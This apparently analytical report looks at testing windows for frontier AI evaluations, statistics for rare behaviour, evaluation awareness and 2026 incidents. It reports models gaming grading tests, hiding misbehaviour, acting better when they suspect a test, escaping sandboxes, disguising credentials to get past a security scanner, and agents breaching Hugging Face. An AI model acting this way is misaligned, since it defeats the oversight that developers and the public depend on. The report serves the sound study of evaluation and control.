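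Anthropic released Opus 4.6 without Apollo's assessment. Its own researchers had tried to get around the model's evaluation awareness by suppressing its internal representations of being in a test. They concluded that evaluation awareness might modestly reduce concerning behaviour, and that Opus 4.6 would have behaved only slightly worse on their tests if it had been much less aware. This is some evidence on the question Apollo left open, but it comes from Anthropic rather than an outside tester.

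Anthropic's staff were also "under time pressure" when they used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software for its own evaluations, analyse the results and fix problems. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such work to influence the tests meant to measure it, but did not consider this a significant risk for Opus 4.6, partly because it had found no evidence of dangerous, coherent misaligned goals. That reasoning is somewhat circular, since some of the evidence came from evaluations the model had helped to run. Anthropic also warned that teams on compressed schedules may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

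### The Financial Times report and OpenAI's replies

On 11 April 2025, shortly before OpenAI released o3, the Financial Times reported that the company had cut back its safety testing. According to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter and reported that staff and outside groups had recently had just days for their evaluations, and that testing had become less thorough, with fewer resources. One current tester called the practice "reckless" and said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*.

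The report contrasted those few days with six months of testing for GPT-4. The comparison is unreliable because OpenAI never said how long any outside expert could use GPT-4, and because at least one tester, METR, had weeks with o3 rather than days. The complaint covered OpenAI's own staff as well as outside groups, so some of the lost time may have been internal testing time.

OpenAI responded to criticism of its shorter testing time by pointing to efficiency gains from automated tests, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. Johannes Heidecke, who leads OpenAI's safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

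Automation is a reasonable answer for existing tests, but less so when testers need to design new scenarios because the model recognises the old ones, as Apollo later found with Opus 4.6. Heidecke's claim is hard to check without an agreed measure of how thorough the testing was.

A former technical employee criticised OpenAI for testing checkpoints of models still in development. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Anthropic later said, similarly, that its own assessments had found no significant differences between the released Sonnet 4.5 and the snapshots it had shared. Anthropic called these snapshots "late", while UK AISI and Apollo referred to an "early snapshot" in their summaries. As with Opus 4.5, the claim depends on Anthropic's own comparison, which can cover only the behaviours Anthropic thought to measure.

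The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had fallen behind on misuse tests it had committed to. In these tests, the company fine-tunes a model, which means training it further on a special dataset, to see how much it could help with a task such as developing a biological weapon. These tests take substantial resources and the help of outside experts. According to the newspaper, OpenAI had performed them only on older, less capable models. In its safety report on o3-mini, for example, OpenAI mentioned a result for a fine-tuned GPT-4o but none for newer models.

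OpenAI responded that no standard required fine-tuning, and that it followed best practices and documented them transparently. The company did not dispute the facts in its reply, as reported. Like METR's caveat about o3, this complaint is about a capability test. Skipping the fine-tuning could have led OpenAI to underestimate what its newer models could do.

Few of the critics gave their names. One who did, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, spoke more about disclosure than about testing time. City AM quotes him as saying that no law required companies to tell the public what their models could really do, and that the companies were "all in a rush".

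Other outlets repeated the story, including Semafor in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). They relied on the same report, so their articles add no evidence beyond the newspaper's eight sources.

### Shared access and rate limits in 2026

In July 2026, a week after the Hugging Face breach, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers also said they were getting far less time to study models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks.

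Axios also reports that evaluators often share a single connection to a model, with a cap on how much they can use it. They quickly reach the cap and can't run large or thorough tests before the release. Published dates don't show this restriction. If four evaluators split the allowance equally, each could make only as many requests in a week as one evaluator with sole access could make in less than two days. A longer testing period would help, but the developer could also raise the cap without delaying the release.

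Money is another constraint. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark that would require models to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. To build it responsibly, EquiStamp would need to buy information about such flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. One AI company dismissed his concern, saying its model could find new flaws on the open internet.

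This expense also weakens the case for relying on automated tests. Once models score near the top of a test, it can no longer measure improvements, however quickly it runs. Anthropic reported in February that Opus 4.6 had saturated all of the company's current cybersecurity evaluations. Evaluators therefore need to build new tests for capabilities as well as propensities, though for capabilities the main reason is that the old tests have become too easy.

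Apart from the remark to Canal, Axios quotes no developer's reply to the complaint about time.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that short testing windows, limited access and expensive benchmarks all seemed "downstream" of one problem, which is that companies give access to their private models voluntarily. He also said that models were cheating more and learning to recognise when they were being evaluated, so evaluators have to work out how those models would behave when they aren't being watched. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, favours testing during training instead of just before public release.

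### Why evaluators might understate or overstate the problem

Chan said of the companies that evaluators "have to stay on their good side". If he is right, evaluators probably hold back some criticism in public. METR has acknowledged that this pressure affects its work. It wrote in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that it depends on strong working relationships with companies. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it set a relatively high bar for contesting companies' redactions.

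Editing normally removes weak, marginal claims, and a complaint about testing time is easy to treat as marginal because it concerns the testing conditions rather than the model. METR had even less freedom over what it published when a company had to approve its report, as with GPT-5.6 Sol.

Evaluators also have reasons to complain. More time and access would let them do better work and give them a larger role in decisions about release. A caveat about time protects an evaluator's reputation if the model later does something the tests missed. METR relies on companies for access and tokens, so it has an interest in the terms they set.

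These incentives matter less for the basic facts in signed statements, because developers have confirmed several of those facts. OpenAI published its own figures for METR's work on GPT-4.5 and o3, and Anthropic acknowledged the short notice on Sonnet 4.5. Whether the time was adequate is a matter of judgement, so the evaluators' incentives matter more there. However, METR predicted that o3 would score higher with more elicitation effort, which others could check.

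Anonymity protects current testers who might otherwise lose their access, but it prevents outsiders from checking their accounts. The Financial Times had eight sources, so its story is unlikely to have come from one disgruntled person. Axios does not say how many testers complained about time or which models they were testing. Their complaint of "days instead of weeks" is consistent with the short windows on record for 2026, but without a named evaluator and model, readers cannot compare it with the time the same evaluator had before.

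## How much time an assessment of a model's tendencies needs

Apollo did not estimate how long its further experiments on Claude Opus 4.6 would take, and it is hard to give a general figure. The time an evaluator needs depends on how rare the behaviour is, how many tests it can run at once, how much it prepared before getting access to the model, and whether signs of a test change the model's behaviour.

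### The stages of the work

An assessment of a model's tendencies has roughly eight stages: setting up, doing first runs, reading the transcripts, forming a hypothesis, building a scenario to test it, checking whether the model recognised the test, repeating the work on a later checkpoint, and writing up the results. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes most of these stages in tests of four models, including a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5. The tests examined whether a model working as a research assistant inside an AI company would sabotage AI safety research.

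An evaluator can do much of the set-up before the model arrives. The institute started with Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model plays the user and makes up the results of the tested model's actions. Without enough guidance, the simulating model often invented suspiciously convenient tools and obviously fake results. So the institute inspected the requests that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sends to the company's servers, and built a simulated version of the agent with similar tools. Once the testing window opens, an evaluator with software like this only has to connect it to the new model.

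For the first runs, the institute varied four features of its scenarios: the aim of the research, the method, whether the research would change the tested model, and whether the model worked alone or with a user. An evaluator can run all the combinations at once if it has enough computing power and a high enough usage cap. The shared, capped connections that testers described to Axios therefore slow this stage in particular.

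Staff can read the transcripts only after the runs. An AI grader flagged a small share of the institute's transcripts as sabotage. Staff then read some of the flagged transcripts and found that all of those were false alarms, mostly because the model had given a reasonable justification for doing a task less well than it could have. Graders reduce the amount of reading, and more staff can divide it up, but an evaluator relying on the grader alone would have reported sabotage that probably never happened.

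The next steps are harder to speed up because they can depend on problems found in the first round of tests. The institute noticed that its simulated user, which had instructions to look for misalignment, sometimes made harmless tasks sound objectionable. For example, it turned a task about improving a model's maths into one about training models to solve homework instead of giving teaching advice, and the tested models sometimes refused. The staff removed the instructions and ran the scenarios again. Refusals fell for Claude Sonnet 4.5 but rose slightly for the Opus 4.5 snapshot, so the instructions did not explain all the refusals.

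A good scenario also has to separate what a model is willing to do from what it is able to do. In *PropensityBench* (2025), the agent can choose between two tools that would complete its task equally well, but the rules clearly forbid one of them. The permitted tool always returns an error, and messages put the agent under pressure. An agent that switches to the forbidden tool therefore shows a tendency rather than a lack of skill.

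AI models can draft such scenarios, but people still need to check them. *The Shadow Self* (2026) reports that automatically generated scenarios could be redundant or logically inconsistent, or could break the study's requirement that they be benign, and that these faults can invalidate an evaluation. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) combined two automated tools with hand-written scenarios based on documented incidents and past red-teaming.

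The evaluator then checks for evaluation awareness. Souly and colleagues searched the transcripts for remarks about being tested, and also asked the models to distinguish test transcripts from records of the institute's staff using Claude Code. On ordinary coding tasks, the best model was right 62% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The models recognised the sabotage scenarios as tests more easily because they noticed that the situations were unusually sensitive and high-stakes.

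Better software can remove clues such as fake-looking tool results, but it can't make a request to retrain the model itself seem ordinary. Souly and colleagues argue that this may matter less than it seems, because the model would probably be just as suspicious of the same request in real use, so the test would still represent its real behaviour. The argument holds only for tasks the model will meet in real use. If a check shows that awareness of being tested has distorted the results, the evaluator has to go back to building scenarios.

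Automation helps most when the evaluator repeats an existing test on a later checkpoint. UK AISI later expanded its early set of scenarios and ran it on pre-release snapshots of Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7. The evaluator still has to wait for the developer to supply the checkpoint, and someone has to read the new transcripts in case the model has changed in ways the old scenarios don't cover. Staff can draft most of the report during testing, but they need the last results to finish it and sometimes the developer's approval to publish it.

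More staff and computing power can shorten the runs, the reading and the drafting. They help much less with the cycle of reading, forming a hypothesis, building a scenario and running it, because each step depends on the one before. If a cycle took four working days, an evaluator could complete one in a week and five in 20 working days.

### How many runs a rare behaviour needs

Suppose an evaluator runs a test *n* times and sees no incident. If the runs are independent and each has the same probability *p* of an incident, the probability of seeing none is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%:

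(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the true rate were higher than the bound, the evaluator would have had a more than 95% chance of seeing at least one incident.

Consider an evaluator that can run 40 copies of an agent at once, day and night, on tasks that take eight hours each. It completes 120 runs a day. If it never sees an incident, it can claim the following:

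| Days of testing | Runs | 95% upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 600 | 0.5%, or 1 in 200 |
| 20 | 2,400 | 0.125%, or 1 in 800 |
| 250 | 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

Extending testing from five days to 20 makes the bound four times tighter but still leaves it far from 1 in 10,000. Even that rate could matter for a widely used model, since a million such tasks a day would produce about 100 incidents.

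The bound depends on the number of runs, so an evaluator can make up for a short window with more computing power. With 500 agents running at once instead of 40, it would complete 30,000 eight-hour runs in 20 days, and with 2,000 it would need only five. Shorter tasks help too, since 40 parallel agents would finish 30,000 ten-minute runs in just over five days. But some behaviours may appear only in long tasks, and 30,000 eight-hour runs would mean paying for 240,000 hours of agent time.

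GPT-6 Astra seriously misbehaved in about 1 in 1,600 of OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, which gives an idea of the rates that matter in practice. An evaluator looking for behaviour at that rate would have about a 31% chance of seeing at least one case in one week of testing (600 runs) and about a 78% chance in four weeks (2,400 runs).

A single incident in 600 runs would raise an evaluator's upper bound on the behaviour's rate only slightly, from 0.5% to about 0.8%. The evaluator would also learn that the behaviour exists and could start investigating its cause.

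The calculation assumes that the evaluator recognises every incident. If its graders and readers catch only half, the bound after 600 runs doubles to 1%.

It also assumes that the runs are independent, which is often unrealistic. The 600 runs might be 20 scenarios repeated 30 times each. If the scenario alone determined whether the model misbehaved, the evaluator would have only 20 independent observations, and could rule out only that the model misbehaves in more than about 14% of such scenarios. Real models fall between these extremes, but the wording of a scenario can matter a great deal, as it did in UK AISI's tests of Astra. An evaluator with spare days may therefore learn more from writing new scenarios than from repeating old ones.

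### When the model behaves differently under test

The bound describes how often the model misbehaves under test conditions. If a model suspected a test in every run and held back because of it, the evaluator would see no incidents, however many runs it did. After 30,000 runs, the bound would be 1 in 10,000, but it would apply only when the model suspected a test and would put no limit on the rate in normal use.

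Partial evaluation awareness is easier to handle if someone can measure its effect. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) cites an experiment from a joint project with OpenAI, in which researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. When they removed passages about being evaluated, the rate of covert actions (misbehaviour the model hides) rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a separate comparison, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such passages.

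Awareness thus made o3 look better than it was, but by a factor of less than two. An evaluator that expected the same effect on a rare behaviour could double its bound to be cautious. But nobody knows the right correction for a new model until they have done a similar experiment on it, and the effect might be much larger for rare, serious misbehaviour than for common covert actions.

UK AISI warned that removing as much detail as possible from the test environment might not stop a model from recognising that it is being tested. In another of the institute's experiments, an agent worked out that it was in an isolated test environment from how it had been deployed and what it knew about the institute's work.

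Counting a model's remarks about being tested is also an unreliable check, because the model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic studied Claude Mythos Preview using probes, which are tools for detecting signs of a concept in a model's internal activity. According to Apollo Research, Anthropic found unspoken awareness of being tested in 6.5% of cases and spoken awareness in 0.8%.

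Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that, in Apollo's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol said it was being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 had. This is hard to interpret, because the model could have been worse at recognising tests or could have mentioned them less. METR (2026) observed "substantial situational awareness" in the same model, as well as reasoning about the test environment, which makes the first explanation less likely.

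Researchers disagree about how much this undermines current evaluations. NPR reports that OpenAI's Dan Selsam wrote that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models in situations where they think nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, agreed that it is very difficult to draw conclusions beyond the specific settings of a test. But he told NPR there is "pretty strong evidence" that current models do not cheat on tasks in pursuit of a very long-term goal. Both could be right, since evidence about today's models may not apply to models that are better at recognising tests.

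### One to three weeks, or 20 business days

Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with one to three weeks can often find only obvious vulnerabilities. They can use basic prompting, simple red-teaming, public benchmarks and other existing tools to get a rough idea of what a model can do. They usually lack the time to design new tests, adapt old ones, build special software around the model or rerun tests that failed.

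Charnock and colleagues expect that evaluators with at least 20 business days, the period in the EU's code of practice, could do all of these things and also repeat tests often enough to get more reliable statistics. This should make them more likely to find hidden capabilities and less likely to overstate a danger because of a faulty test.

The account is plausible but rests on limited evidence. Charnock and colleagues reviewed published evaluation reports, standards and research, and held discussions with experts, but did not run an experiment. They cite a METR report and a joint evaluation by the British and American institutes as evidence that short periods limit testing. They found no developer that appeared to have given outside evaluators more than 20 business days, so they had few, if any, real cases of what longer access achieves.

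The paper is about dangerous capabilities, and its conclusions may not fully apply to tendencies. Extra time to build new scenarios is probably even more useful in a propensity evaluation, because the evaluator often doesn't know in advance which situation will bring out the behaviour. But a month of propensity tests can be uninformative if the model can tell it is being tested, whereas a month spent on a capability test would normally at least improve how well the evaluator elicits the capability.

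There is also little reason to think that evaluations change abruptly between three weeks and four, since three working weeks are 15 business days, only five fewer than four weeks. UK AISI used custom software and varied scenarios in its eight days of work on Claude Opus 4.5, which is more than Charnock and colleagues expect from such a short window. This was possible partly because UK AISI had based some of the scenarios on its experience with Sonnet 4.5 and an earlier checkpoint of Opus 4.5, so the eight days understate how much time went into the evaluation.

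Evaluators without that preparation may have to test less. NPR reports that SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five business days to assess GPT-6 Astra and reduced the scope of its work to fit, but ended up with only four. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies the capabilities of AI systems, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. With so little notice, they can't do much of the preparation in advance.

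Charnock and colleagues suggest that a developer can partly make up for a short testing window with better access. For example, it could show evaluators the probability the model assigned to each possible next word. Evaluators could then get statistically reliable results from fewer samples, because they would not have to estimate those probabilities by running the model repeatedly. This should work best for short answers. In an eight-hour task, a model makes many choices that depend on what happened earlier, so evaluators would probably still need many full runs.

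### Experiments on effort and findings

A few experiments measure how much evaluators find with a given amount of work. In the most informative of them, the researchers planted the bad behaviour, so they could count what the evaluators missed.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a lighter version of Anthropic's pre-release audit. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or making harmful changes to code, but did not train them to hide it. Two other versions had no sabotage training. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. Sam Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

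Bowman classified all five models correctly. The automated auditor alone would have caught only one of the three saboteurs. It almost always flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts from the other two, but the sabotage was not apparent in its overall summary and average scores, which also reflected many cases of merely erratic behaviour. Bowman found the sabotage by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

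Two hours of expert reading raised the number of saboteurs caught from one to three, after automation had done the slow work of producing and sorting the transcripts. Bowman still missed some evidence. For instance, when researchers gave one saboteur the opening words "The next time I'm deployed", it continued with a plan to insert vulnerabilities and backdoors. He might have found this with more time, but it would not have changed his verdict.

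A two-hour review would probably work less well on a more careful saboteur than this result suggests. All three models sometimes sabotaged tasks openly, and some stated their intentions in their reasoning. Treutlein and colleagues write that a model would be much harder to catch if it only made its work slightly worse, in ways that looked like honest mistakes. An auditor might then have to compare average performance across many tasks, which their automated auditor did not do effectively.

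The experiment was unrealistically hard in one respect, because even the two benign models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do, which made the sabotage harder to notice. If the comparison had been with the released version of Sonnet 4.5, the automated auditor's scores would have been enough to identify all three sabotaging models.

Anthropic had used this kind of blind test before. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, four teams investigated a model without knowing that the company had trained it to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers. Anthropic later tested automated auditors in a similar way. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent found seven of ten behaviours that researchers had planted in test models. Evaluators of a real model don't know how many problems it has, so they cannot tell what share of them they have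 found.

UK AISI measured the benefit of preparation by comparing its custom software with the original Petri. Sonnet 4.5 judged the institute's version less test-like 74% of the time, and every model the institute compared was less likely to mention being tested under that version. But the models could still tell the sabotage scenarios from ordinary use.

None of these experiments compared short and long access to the same model, so they do not show how much a fourth week would add to the first three. A developer could test this by planting several behaviours in a model and giving one group of evaluators a week to find them and a comparable group a month. Until someone does, the case for a particular number of days rests mostly on evaluators' judgement and on calculations of how much testing it takes to observe rare behaviours.

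### Why more time may not be enough

METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows that a measurement can fail for reasons other than too few runs. METR had better access than many outside testers get, but cheating undermined its estimate of how long a software task the model could complete half the time.

The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In some tasks, it hid code in its early submissions that revealed information about the secret tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR then had to decide how to count these attempts:

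| Treatment of cheating | Estimated task length | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not stated |

Leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the middle estimate is so uncertain. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

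More runs of the same tasks would have produced more cheating and left METR with the same choice, although more time to rewrite the tasks might have helped. METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. In this case, the extra information partly made up for the failed measurement.

METR's later work is stronger evidence that time alone is not enough. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, it studied how fast Anthropic was improving its models, with access to internal data, unreleased results and staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that after 11 weeks, METR estimated that progress was nearly twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but that it could be anywhere from 1.3 to three times as fast. METR also changed its view of possible obstacles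 to further progress several times during the study. Because the study was about the speed of research rather than a model's tendencies, it is only indirect evidence of how long assessing those tendencies would take.

Evaluators of public models don't have to finish before a release, but they also face measurement problems. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported on METR's tests of public models and found that capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

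METR did not try to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's alignment in depth, because it thought limited capabilities were still the more important barrier to a catastrophic loss of control. It noted that the model cheated and concealed misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported such behaviour, since this suggested the company would also notice something worse. But it said it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they could have learned to avoid detection. Some incidents already hinted at this. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

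An assessment that finds no problems could therefore mean that the model is safe or that it is good at hiding them. METR wrote that a traditional evaluation before release cannot determine which is true, because doing so requires "deep access to internal systems".

### Apollo's case for access to a model's internals

Apollo Research and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute made a related argument in May 2026. Tests for loss of control look for behaviour such as deception. A model that can deceive and can tell when it is being tested could behave well until its release. Evaluators with black-box access, who can only send the model prompts and read what it writes, might get the same results from this model as from an honest one.

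Reading a model's chain of thought reveals awareness of being tested only if that awareness appears in the text. To find out whether the awareness changes behaviour, researchers need more than black-box access, because they have to edit the model's reasoning, as in the o3 experiment, or suppress its internal representation of being in a test, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

Apollo therefore wants outside evaluators to have white-box access, which lets them examine the model's internal activity. It also wants them to be able to fine-tune the model and use versions with fewer safeguards. Apollo argues that if a developer has a method of making a model less aware of tests, outside evaluators should get an equivalent. More generally, it argues that they should have the same kinds of access as the developer's own testers unless the developer can show that they don't need it.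 Everything METR had for GPT-5.6 Sol, including the raw chain of thought, counts as black-box access under the definitions of Charnock and colleagues.

The strongest evidence for the proposal is that developers have already used this approach to learn things that outsiders could not have found. But Apollo overstates its case when it says evaluators must assume that a model's awareness of being tested always materially affects black-box results. The effect on o3 was large but far from total, and Anthropic concluded that it was modest for Opus 4.6. Apollo also has a financial interest in the outcome, since it sells its expertise in this kind of testing to developers and governments.

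White-box methods have their own uncertainties. A probe meant to detect a model's belief that it is in a test can instead detect its caution about a sensitive request, and suppressing an internal representation may also affect other behaviour. Wider access also creates security risks. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators could use a model's internal data to reconstruct parts of it, or that someone could steal what they learn. They think developers can reduce these risks by keeping the model on their own servers or having evaluators work on site. Apollo similarly suggests isolated testing environments.

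White-box access would probably increase the time evaluators need, at least initially. They would have to learn how a new model represents concepts such as being tested, then check that their tools work on it. Charnock and colleagues expect these more experimental methods to take more than 20 business days. They also note that evaluators generally need more time to use additional access, so a developer might gain little by opening up a model's internals for only three days. Apollo wants developers to start building the necessary infrastructure now, which would at least spare evaluators from spending their first days with a new model getting the connection to work.

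## What came to light outside the testing window

In 2026, AI companies learned of several serious problems while training a model, testing it themselves or using it for their own work. These incidents are a rough test of whether longer outside review would help. A problem supports a longer window if outside evaluators would have found it with a few more weeks of access, but extra time alone would have helped less if finding it took a different kind of test or real use.

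### Failures in OpenAI's internal use

Around May 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model, designed to work by itself for very long periods, had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. On 20 July, OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that the model had also misbehaved during limited internal use, in ways that the company's existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI had paused access to the model as a result.

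When this model ran into a restriction, it often kept looking for a way around it, whereas earlier models stopped. OpenAI once had it compete on a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told it to post its results only to the company's Slack, but the benchmark's instructions required submission on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the benchmark's instructions. After an hour, it found a weakness in its sandbox (the closed environment meant to block outside access) and submitted its work publicly. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own submissions.

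In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. A security scanner blocked its first attempt, so it disguised its credential and stated that it was doing this to get past the scanner. OpenAI concluded that each step in a long task can look acceptable even when the whole sequence is not.

OpenAI made four changes before it restored limited access. It wrote new tests based on the failures and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, which its models had been worse at. It also built a monitor that reviews the whole course of a task and can pause it, and it gave users a better view of what the model was doing. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions. OpenAI gave no figure, but judged all the missed actions to be of low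 severity. That rating seems too low for one of them, a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on the machine, which did nothing only because it timed out.

OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, because test conditions never perfectly match real use. It therefore wants to combine testing with limited, monitored deployment that can be paused or reversed. The conclusion is reasonable, although it also suits OpenAI's preference for releasing models in stages.

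However, both of OpenAI's main examples seem to come from test-like settings rather than everyday work. The first happened during what OpenAI calls an internal evaluation, and in the second the model was trying to get into an evaluation's systems. An outside evaluator who gave the model a long task, conflicting instructions and an imperfect sandbox might have seen the same behaviour within a day, so different tests would probably have helped more than more weeks of testing.

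Very short testing windows are less useful for long-running models. Evaluators can run many copies of a model at once, but they cannot shorten a single task. OpenAI expects long-running models to work for hours, days or even weeks, and a week-long task does not fit into the three days Apollo Research had with GPT-6 Astra.

### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills. They escaped the test environment while trying to complete their assignment, compromised outside accounts and gained access to the company's systems, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that two OpenAI models took part. Each ran as many separate agents. METR's brief independent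 investigation, published on 26 August, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had exchanged messages, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked.

Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. It published its account of the long-running model the same day. The new monitoring described in that account had been running for several weeks by then, but it either did not cover the hacking test or did not stop the breach.

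A longer review before release would not have prevented this, because the harm happened during testing. With the same weak containment, more days of testing would have given the agents more chances to escape. Outside evaluators face the same danger when they test a model's hacking skills with its safeguards off. Anthropic has also reported incidents in which test versions of its models accessed other organisations' systems, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

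Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research wrote after the breach that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm", Axios reports. He expects a smart misaligned model to do harm before release, during training or internal tests. Former METR researcher Lawrence Chan thought earlier testing, tighter sandboxes and monitoring would all help, but that it is hard to build a secure container for something much smarter than its builders.

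OpenAI's own response was mostly about containment. It paused some of its frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, to strengthen its network controls, isolation, monitoring and alignment training. According to its safety overview for Astra, it also began encrypting checkpoints and monitoring the full record of its models' work, including their chains of thought. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company acknowledged that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as the models become more capable.

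OpenAI's monitoring appears to have improved by the time of a second escape, on 20 September, when an agent in training that should have been offline reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. In July, OpenAI had not connected the attack to its own agents until a week after it ended. The company then paused training of its most capable models and, Bloomberg reports, resumed it only after cutting off their internet access.

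OpenAI also built a new evaluation based on the breach, which measures whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its intended scope. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did, according to OpenAI. But in UK AISI's simulated hacking exercise, Astra completed an unauthorised attack on outside software in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. OpenAI's system card had given a rate of 12% for Astra in one version of the exercise.

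More runs of OpenAI's own test would not have revealed that Astra could do worse than its predecessor. The institute ran its simulations without OpenAI's standard safeguards, so the results don't show how often Astra would attack real targets.

### The months before Mythos reached the public

Anthropic started using the first version of Claude Mythos internally on 24 February 2026, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay that criticises such delays. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that the company initially considered the model too dangerous to release and gave only a handful of organisations access. On 9 June, 15 weeks after internal use began, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Mythos itself was still not on general release in late June.

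Fifteen weeks is much longer than any outside testing window with reliable dates. But it is unclear how much of that time outside evaluators had with the model, and their published results give little indication of what more time would have added.

METR tested an early version in March and added the result to its public chart on 8 May. It estimated that the model could complete half of the software tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. METR could not be more precise because it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. More weeks of testing with the same tasks would not have helped, because METR needed longer and harder ones.

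UK AISI found that Mythos Preview completed one of the institute's simulated network attacks in three of ten runs. A newer checkpoint of the model later completed it in six of ten. Because the two results came from different versions, they don't show that longer testing reveals more ability.

Even the improvement between checkpoints is uncertain with so few runs. If both checkpoints had a 45% chance of success on each run, their results would still differ by at least three runs out of ten about a quarter of the time.

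Anthropic used the months before June at least partly to develop safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the company initially thought no existing safeguards were sufficient. Fable 5 came with new ones to stop ordinary users from using it to hack infrastructure or asking it about sensitive biology. The main concern was therefore misuse by people, which Anthropic already knew the model made easier. A developer may need months to build safeguards against a danger it has already found, but this doesn't show that outside evaluators need months to find one.

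### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On 28 September The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had scrapped the release after internal safety tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users accurately what it had done.

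GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which the Journal did not identify, according to Free Press Journal. The model sometimes continued a task without asking permission or used outside tools when this was unsafe. It had improved at finishing difficult tasks instead of giving up early. Digital Trends reports that Jain said it was hard to balance persistence and restraint, and that OpenAI planned to investigate the cause of the decline.

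There is no public evidence that outside evaluators had any part in the decision. Mint, Eastern Eye and Digital Trends attribute it to OpenAI's internal testing, and none names an outside organisation that had tested GPT-6.1 Astra. Mint and Eastern Eye also describe UK AISI's results on unauthorised attacks, but those results were for the model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. They concerned a similar problem, so they may have made OpenAI more cautious about the successor, but OpenAI has not said so.

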